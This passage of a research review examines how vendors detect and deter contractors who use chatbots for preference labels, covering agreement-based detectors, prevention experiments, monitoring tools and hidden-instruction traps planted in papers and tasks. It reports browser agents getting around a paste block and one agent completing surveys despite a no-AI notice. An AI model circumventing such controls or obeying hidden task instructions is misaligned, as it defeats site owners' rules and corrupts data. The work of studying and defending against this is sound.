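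A weaker assumption is enough if contractors judge some items honestly and copy or guess the rest, which the researchers call naive strategies. Honest workers then need only have more leftover agreement with one another than copiers have with honest workers or with other copiers. This held when the vendor used the same model as the copiers, except with GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 labels had a leftover association of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people.

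Workers who copied GPT-4 could therefore score well if most of the colleagues they were compared with also copied it. This rarely happened in the simulations, because at most a fifth of the workers copied a model. A vendor most needs the method on a project where copying is widespread, but it may fail there.

The guarantee for naive strategies also doesn't cover workers who mix their own judgement with a chatbot's on the same item, which is a realistic way to work. A contractor can do this with little effort by reading both answers, forming an opinion and letting a chatbot settle the close calls, although Zhang and colleagues describe such strategies as complex and impractical. Carol, who told *New Scientist* that she began by asking a chatbot to check her work, might have used it in a similar way.

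Better models could also weaken the method by predicting honest contractors' choices too well. Suppose a model captures everything that honest contractors have in common, and they depart from its choices only through individual taste or carelessness. Where the model chooses "A", each contractor chooses "B" on a random 10% of items. Two contractors then agree 82% of the time, whether their answers are compared on the same item or on different ones, so they score 0, just like copiers. The researchers acknowledge a related limit, that the score may reward the wrong kind of agreement if models become much better than people at the task.

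### Guessing which chatbot the contractor used

The vendor also has to condition on labels from the model the copiers used. When Zhang and colleagues conditioned on a different model's labels, the copied labels often remained substantially associated with honest workers' labels. Copiers can then get credit for agreement that comes from their chatbot, because the vendor has adjusted for a different one.

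The researchers suggest calculating the score once for each model that contractors might have used and keeping the lowest result. An honest contractor should score reasonably well every time, while a cheater should score badly when the vendor tries the model they used. In the researchers' test, each cheater used one of two models at random, the vendor tried both, and the method was again the most robust. They didn't report what happens when a contractor uses a model that isn't on the vendor's list.

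A longer list makes that less likely but gives honest contractors more chances to be wrongly flagged. If an honest contractor had an independent 5% chance of falling below the cutoff for each of five models, the chance of falling below it at least once would be 23%. The true figure would be lower, because someone who scores well against one model tends to score well against similar ones, but the vendor would still need a stricter cutoff for a longer list.

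Zhang and colleagues argue that copying is less of a problem if every cheater uses a different model, because the cheaters' labels then have less in common and older methods can detect them as unusual. That was reasonable for the models they tested, three of which were small. It is less convincing for today's leading chatbots, which may all choose what most people would.

### Critiques and other written judgements

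Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach on written judgements, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 scores, one for each topic, such as novelty or experiment design. A topic got 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 if the review didn't mention it. The researchers then removed the part of each review's list of scores that pointed in the same direction as the list for an AI-written review, and compared what was left.

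This worked better than comparing the full lists, though the researchers call it preliminary. It could help a vendor check critiques because it compares opinions instead of wording. A contractor would keep most of their score if they reached their own conclusions and had a chatbot polish the prose, but would lose it if they reworded the chatbot's opinions.

### What these results mean for a project

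Neither paper reports how many honest people its method would flag at a cutoff strict enough for a vendor to use. The AUROC alone doesn't determine this number, but it can give a rough estimate if the suspicion scores of honest and cheating contractors follow two bell curves of equal width.

With J-Detector's AUROC of 0.77, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of honest groups would catch about 27% of the AI-made ones, and one that wrongly flagged 1% would catch about 10%. With the conditioned score's average AUROC of 0.85, the shares caught at those same error rates would be about 43% and 20%.

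In the earlier example of a project with 10,000 contractors, 200 of whom use AI, either method would flag 98 honest contractors at a false-positive rate of 1%. The conditioned score would catch about 39 of the 200 AI users, so more than two thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent. J-Detector, with one group of four labels from each contractor, would catch about 20. Larger groups would improve J-Detector's results, but honest people whose preferences match a model's would still look suspicious however many labels the vendor added.

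A vendor could still use either method to decide whose work to examine first. It could also compare whole batches, where a mistake about one person matters less. A sharp drop in the average conditioned score after a change in pay or time limits would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't identify individual contractors.

### Were the human labels really human?

Both teams treated the existing labels in their datasets as human-made. Li and colleagues call them reliable references, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as the work of people who made an effort. HelpSteer3 and the preference data postdate ChatGPT's release, so some of these labels could have come from chatbots. HelpSteer3's vendors took steps to prevent this, but nobody has shown how well those steps worked.

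In Zhang and colleagues' study, the original workers outscored every kind of simulated cheater on average, but some scored below the cheaters' average. The researchers suggest that a few of these workers may have been cheating or may have received unusually difficult items, but the data are not enough to tell which.

Hidden cheating among the supposedly honest workers would make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 10% of them had copied in the same way as the simulated cheaters. A detector with a true AUC of 0.89 would then appear to score 0.85, because it can't do better than chance at separating two groups of copiers. The cheating would also affect J-Detector's training, since the classifier would learn from AI-made labels marked as human.

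The simulated cheaters probably have the opposite effect. In the conditioned-score tests, the copiers took every label from a model, and the vendor usually had the same model and prompt. In J-Detector's tests, the models followed a standard prompt written by the researchers. Real contractors can word their requests differently, switch chatbots, copy labels only for difficult items or change a few answers by hand. Most of these tactics would make them harder to detect. We can't tell which of the two errors is larger without data on real cheaters.

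The uncertainty matters most for the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the contractors in a dataset that everyone assumes was labeled by humans. If 10% of all the contractors had used a chatbot, those flags could all be mistakes or all be correct. A vendor that doesn't know which can't tell an accused contractor how often the method is wrong.

Precautions during data collection help, but they don't rule out AI use. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and added several checks for bots. A determined worker could still have read a text on one screen and asked a chatbot about it on another.

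Labels from before ChatGPT are less likely to have been made by AI. ANTIQUE appeared in 2020, so J-Detector's AUROC of 0.933 on that dataset is the best evidence that it can separate a model's judgements from people's. But ANTIQUE's crowdworkers judged how relevant answers were to a question, not which of two chatbot answers they preferred.

Some preference labels are also old enough, including the comparisons that OpenAI collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* in 2020. Neither team tested its method on them. Testing on these labels could give a believable false-positive rate for choices between short summaries by the models of that time. To find out whether that rate holds for long answers from current chatbots, a vendor would need new labels from people it was sure had worked without AI help.

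## What do monitoring contractors and changing the task achieve?

In a randomised experiment on a writing task, banning chatbots and making them awkward to use cut their estimated use by almost half. No one appears to have run a similar experiment on preference labelling, where most monitoring tools record much less than they do on writing tasks. A contractor who consults a chatbot on a phone may leave no trace. Changing the task can give a vendor more to examine, but researchers have tested few of these changes on people doing preference labelling.

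### The 2023 prevention experiment

After their Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to prevent large language model use in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. On 23 July 2023, they paid 720 Prolific workers £10 an hour to each summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups of about 80, one for each combination of three sets of instructions and three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot.

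The first set of instructions said only that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. The second indirectly discouraged chatbot use by asking workers to write "in your own words". The third told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor for it. Some groups saw the abstract as ordinary text. Others saw it as an image, which they couldn't paste into a chatbot, or worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

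The researchers estimated chatbot use with a classifier similar to the one in their Mechanical Turk study:

| Instructions | Ordinary text | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

When the researchers analysed all nine groups together, the direct request and both obstacles each significantly reduced chatbot use. The indirect request reduced it by 2 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.38). The direct request combined a ban with a warning about monitoring, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

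The researchers also looked for two near-certain signs of chatbot use: a set of blank lines that ChatGPT's website sometimes added to copied text, and finishing faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80. For a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary, that means finishing in under two minutes and 15 seconds. These signs flagged 10.9% of the group with no request or obstacle, and nobody in the group that received a direct request and couldn't paste. But blocking pasting also stops the blank lines from appearing, so some of that drop reflects lost evidence rather than less cheating. Asking workers afterwards didn't make up for the lost evidence, because only 11 of the 31 people flagged across all the groups admitted using AI, even though the researchers had promised to pay them regardless.

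Preventing chatbot use didn't improve the summaries. Those that the classifier attributed to chatbots kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for the rest. They were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared wording, compared with 27.1%. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the version later published in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that the prevention measures had no significant effect on how varied the summaries were overall. This isn't surprising, since a drop from 28% to 16% means only about nine fewer chatbot summaries in a group of 80. The direct request lowered the share of key terms kept by 5.8% (p = 0.003), with a similar result among summaries classified as human. The researchers suspect that honest workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

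Showing the text as an image would now stop few people from using ChatGPT, because it began accepting images in September 2023, two months after the experiment.

### A trial from 2025

A smaller trial suggests that the results depend heavily on who does the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. On Prolific, they suspected four of 50 people of using a chatbot. They suspected none of another 50 whom they asked to promise not to use AI, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

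On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin suspected 83.7% of participants in the ordinary survey of using a chatbot. They then blocked copying and pasting for a second group and estimated that at least 27.5% used one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first relied largely on paste records, which the second group couldn't produce. About 29% of the second group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Nearly 14% had no keystroke record, which suggests that they had disabled the page's tracking and perhaps its block on pasting. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.

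Researchers already use many of these measures. Velutharambath and colleagues asked the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot-written answers what precautions they had taken beforehand. Of the 31 who had taken any, 21 had warned workers about AI and ten had disabled copying and pasting. These precautions evidently didn't stop every worker from using a chatbot, but the figures don't show how often precautions fail, because researchers who noticed no chatbot text aren't included.

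### Pastes, keystrokes and time

Copy-and-paste records are good evidence of whether written work is AI-generated if the vendor looks for the right pattern. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of participants who were able to copy or paste did so at least once, so a single instance is weak evidence. The researchers flagged people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or who pasted text as many times as there were open questions. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting.

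Copy-and-paste records are harder to interpret when a contractor only chooses between two answers, because the contractor has no chatbot text to paste back. The record might show that they copied both answers, but they might have done that to check a fact. A contractor who sends the chatbot a screenshot of the task copies no text. Even for written answers, counting how often people left the survey page was unreliable, with an F1 of 0.545. Suspected chatbot users and everyone else clicked the mouse almost the same number of times.

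The evidence on whether AI users finish faster is contradictory. In the 2023 experiment, workers who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster. In the 2025 survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of ten minutes and the others took six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use told Velutharambath and colleagues that unusually fast work was one of the signs.

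Contractors may also leave the whole task to a browser agent, an AI system that operates websites by itself. Xu and Malkin tested three agents on their own survey in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so it got stuck when the page blocked pasting. Anthropic's Claude got around the block by filling in the text boxes without producing ordinary keyboard events, but the missing events could reveal the agent. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts.

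A written ban worked better on these agents than it did on people in the 2023 experiment. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 surveys. A vendor can add such a notice to a preference task at almost no cost. But if an agent ignores the notice, the vendor will have less to examine than in a survey, because choosing an answer takes only a click.

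### Screenshots and tracking software

Commercial monitoring tools record far more than a web page can. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, products such as Hubstaff and Teramind track keystrokes, idle time and the applications in use, and take screenshots at random intervals.

Bob, who told *New Scientist* that he was promoted after secretly using AI, relied on such screenshots to catch other workers using it. HuffPost Greece reports that some workers had ChatGPT open in another tab or minimised, and that desktop folder names gave others away. Screenshots can reveal AI use even when a task involves no writing, so they suit preference labels better than paste records do.

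Random screenshots can catch a contractor who often uses a chatbot, even if each screenshot is unlikely to show it. Suppose the software takes one screenshot at a random moment in every ten-minute task, and the contractor has a chatbot on screen for 30 seconds of each task. Each screenshot has a 5% chance of showing the chatbot, but over 60 tasks the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If the contractor used the chatbot on only six of those tasks, the chance would be about 26%. A screenshot might also show a chatbot that the contractor had opened for something unrelated to the task.

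Mercor monitors contractors with a program called Insightful. According to 科技迷M, it timed a television writer named Chris to the second and showed a prompt asking whether he was working if he hadn't typed for several minutes. Time that it classified as unproductive could be deducted from his pay. Checking for typing is a poor fit for preference labelling, which is mostly reading.

Chris feared losing his place on the project, so he switched Insightful off while he read instructions, to appear faster. If he exceeded the time limit, he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid. The retail specialist who turned to chatbots also switched it off. A gap in the record can therefore come from an honest person's unpaid work as well as from cheating.

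### Identity checks

Vendors check identities partly to stop banned contractors from returning under another name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that Outlier looks for VPN use, sends a code to the applicant's phone and asks for photo identification, but that a trade in accounts undermines these checks. In the investigators' experiment, an account seller began opening an account using someone else's Spanish phone number and a service that made his connection appear to come from a Spanish home. The investigators stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so the experiment doesn't show whether the account would have passed that check.

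Internet addresses can also reveal coordinated work. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of participants in the ordinary Mechanical Turk survey came from closely related addresses, compared with none on Prolific. But an identity check can at best confirm who is using an account, and a verified dermatologist can still ask a chatbot which answer is better.

### What a second device leaves unseen

A contractor can photograph two answers with a phone, ask a chatbot to choose between them, and click on its choice. The monitored computer records a few minutes on the page and then a choice, as it would if the contractor had read both answers. It records no copying, pasting or chatbot window. Screen recording and locked-down browsers, which Xu and Malkin suggest for surveys, have the same weakness.

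Written work takes more effort to disguise, because the contractor has to retype the chatbot's text. Xu and Malkin argue that retyping would save no time, which is plausible for a short survey. But typing out a 600-word rubric at 40 words a minute takes 15 minutes, while writing one without a chatbot can take hours. Keystroke records might still help, since people who are composing often pause, delete and rewrite. Xu and Malkin suggest comparing typing rhythms and counting backspaces, but their analysis of keystroke timing found nothing suspicious.

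A webcam might show a contractor's phone if the contractor held it in view, but the vendor would have to film people in their homes, which seems too intrusive for a task that only involves choosing between two buttons.

### Privacy and trust

Contractors often use their own computers, so a random screenshot taken to monitor their work may include a bank statement or a message from a doctor. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* links algorithmic surveillance and automated decisions to unstable jobs and unpredictable wages for data workers.

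The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, so a vendor could probably justify recording pastes on its own task page more easily than taking screenshots of a contractor's entire screen. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so automatically dismissing contractors because of a suspicion score would be legally risky.

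Intrusive monitoring may also drive away contractors who have other options. Those who stay may be the ones who most need the money, and they have the strongest reason to cut corners when time limits shrink. No one appears to have measured this effect, and a vendor would miss it by comparing only the number of cheaters before and after installing the software.

### Hidden instructions

Another approach is to hide an instruction in the task that a person won't see but a chatbot will follow. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2026, when some of their peer reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid text in the papers instructing a model to include certain phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and submitted the review it wrote would unknowingly submit those phrases too.

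The organisers flagged about 800 reviews and checked each one by hand, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical essay about the operation. They then rejected the offending reviewers' own papers, 497 in all (Choi, 2026, *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse*). Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 2% of authors were caught.

Many more reviewers probably broke the rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents subject to the ban said they had used a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, so they may not be typical. The hidden text also couldn't catch a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain one equation or polish a paragraph. The lack of a hit is therefore only weak evidence that a reviewer followed the rule, even though a hit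 is strong evidence of AI use.

NeurIPS used the same method later in the year. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) quotes two of the phrases NeurIPS used, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". A person could write either, but is much less likely to write both. If honest reviewers used each phrase in one review in 1,000, and the phrases occurred independently, both would appear by chance in one review in a million.

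Some reviewers found the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw it after converting a paper to another format and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate him. The Scientist reports that he wrote on LinkedIn that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls the method viable. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that reviewers will check for hidden text next year.

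No one appears to have published a trial of this method on crowdworkers or preference labels. Xu and Malkin mention anecdotal success with it in surveys but didn't test it. A preference label can't contain a telltale phrase, so the vendor would have to influence the choice itself. It could take pairs in which one answer is clearly worse and hide an instruction to choose that one.

Suppose a vendor plants five such pairs, honest contractors pick the worse answer 5% of the time, and a copier's chatbot obeys the instruction 70% of the time. Flagging anyone who picks the worse answer at least three times would catch 84% of copiers and wrongly flag only about one honest contractor in 860. This separates the two groups much better than ordinary labels do, because the vendor has created a difference between the chatbot's choices and people's.

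The 70% figure is invented, and it may be far too high for a chatbot that resists instructions hidden in other text. Invisible words wouldn't appear in a contractor's screenshot or photograph, so using the second device defeats this method too. A blind contractor's screen reader might read them aloud. The vendor would also need to remove the planted pairs from the training data.

### Written reasons

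Asking contractors to explain each choice gives a reviewer something to read. The most useful explanations refer to a particular detail, such as a contradiction between a story's beginning and its ending, because a reviewer can check whether the detail is there. Text detectors add little when an explanation is only a sentence long.

A chatbot can write the reason as easily as it can make the choice, though, and a contractor may use it for only one of them. In the 2025 survey, only 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used chatbots for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A contractor could likewise choose at random and then ask a chatbot to defend the choice. A vendor that found an AI-written reason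 would know that the contractor had broken the rules, but not whether a chatbot had also made the choice.

Requiring reasons could also encourage chatbot use, because it makes each label slower to produce and adds the kind of work that chatbots do best. No published experiment seems to have tested whether requiring reasons for preference labels increases or reduces copying.

An unrelated question can sometimes expose chatbot use more clearly. Xu and Malkin asked everyone who they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing, while only one of the other 153 did. But 30 of the 46 didn't name a scientist, and contractors who see the question every week will soon answer it themselves.

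### Finer ratings and repeated items

AI use is much easier to detect when contractors give several ratings per answer instead of a single choice, at least in tests on labels that researchers generated with models. But several ratings take longer to give, so a vendor that asks for five and pays for one may lead more contractors to cheat, even if it also gets better evidence of cheating.

Repeating an item tests whether a contractor makes the same choice twice. This catches random guessing, since a guesser repeats an earlier choice only half the time, but it is much less useful against copying. Suppose honest contractors repeat 85% of their choices and copiers 90%. With 20 repeated pairs, an honest contractor's score has a standard error of eight percentage points, so the five-point difference would be too small to detect reliably. The vendor would need about 460 repeats for the difference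 to reach three standard errors.

Repeating a pair with the answers in reverse order could help detect a contractor who copies a chatbot's choices, if the chatbot tends to favour whichever answer comes first. But people can have that habit too, and a contractor who remembers the pair may repeat the old choice without rereading the answers. Repeated items are an old way to check that people work carefully, but nobody seems to have tested them as a way to find AI-made preference labels.

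### Supervised sessions

In-person supervision is the most direct way to prevent copying, because a supervisor can see a phone that software can't, but it is expensive. If each comparison takes ten minutes, 1,000 comparisons take 167 hours of contractors' time, and a supervisor watching ten people at once would need about 17 hours. That is affordable for a test set, but 300,000 comparisons would take 5,000 hours of supervision.

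Contractors may also work differently when someone is watching. Xu and Malkin first tried their survey in person with 88 student volunteers and randomly assigned each one to use a chatbot or not. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but the students didn't. Labels collected under supervision can therefore provide trustworthy examples of human choices, but they are a less reliable guide to how contractors behave at home.

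### Should developers ban AI or permit it?

One reason to ban AI use is that the developer is paying for human judgement and could query a model itself for much less. A clear rule also helps honest contractors understand what the developer expects. Neither experiment suggests that a ban is enough by itself. Under a broad ban, a contractor who uses AI to correct a comma breaks the rule just as much as one who copies every choice from it.

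Limited permission isn't easy to enforce either. Some ICML reviewers were allowed to give papers to a language model for help, but had to judge the paper and write the review themselves. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents under this policy admitted to at least one prohibited use. Dudík compared the two policies by randomly assigning some reviewers to each. The policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or acceptance decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

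This result offers some reassurance that allowing AI assistance needn't distort average judgements. But many people under the ban used AI anyway, which would make the two groups look more alike. Similar averages could also hide changes to individual scores, which matter when a developer trains on each label.

### Pay and contracts

Others argue that vendors should deal with the reasons people cheat. Alice told *New Scientist* that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. CWA, an American union, similarly says that AI systems will improve only if data workers are treated as skilled workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found Outlier advertisements in Britain that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour. Mercor, by contrast, says its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, according to CBS News' *Workers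 are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*.

So low pay can't be the whole explanation, but even well-paid work may be insecure. 科技迷M describes a writer, Katya, whose first Mercor project was paused two days after she started and then cancelled. On a later project, she had harder tasks with the same time limit and was paid $8 an hour less.

Steadier work would give contractors more to lose if they are caught using a chatbot. For a contractor who thinks there is a 5% chance that a reviewer will catch them, the expected loss is $25 if they expect to earn $500 more from the project, but $2,000 if they expect to earn $40,000 over the next year. Raising the pay per task has a less certain effect, because it also increases the reward for finishing quickly with a chatbot. Paying for all the time a task takes when done honestly would remove much of that reward.

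This argument is plausible, but no one appears to have tested it by randomly varying contractors' pay or job security and measuring their chatbot use. ChatGPT use was more common on better-paid Prolific submissions, but those submissions also took longer, so the difference doesn't settle the question.

### Recorded assistance and routing

A developer could instead provide an AI assistant and record everything it contributes. Contractors would have less reason to hide their chatbot use, and the developer would know which labels the assistant had influenced. People tend to adopt suggestions they see before deciding, so a better design would save the contractor's own choice first, then show the assistant's suggestion and save any revision separately.

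*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* recommends first asking whether a project needs to represent human opinions and, if so, whether it needs to capture their variety. Projects that collect preference labels often need both. Letting contractors use a language model is easier to justify when they are checking facts in an answer than when they are deciding which of two stories people would enjoy more.

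A developer can also divide the items between people and models, which is called routing. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels. They used those predictions to decide which comparisons to send to people. The resulting mixture produced a better reward model than human or AI labels alone.

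Routing reduces the number of human labels a developer has to buy, so the developer could pay more for each one and supervise the work more closely. But the router has to learn from examples with known human choices. If contractors had secretly copied those choices from a model similar to the AI labeler, the supposedly human labels would differ little from the AI labels, and the router would send too few items to people.
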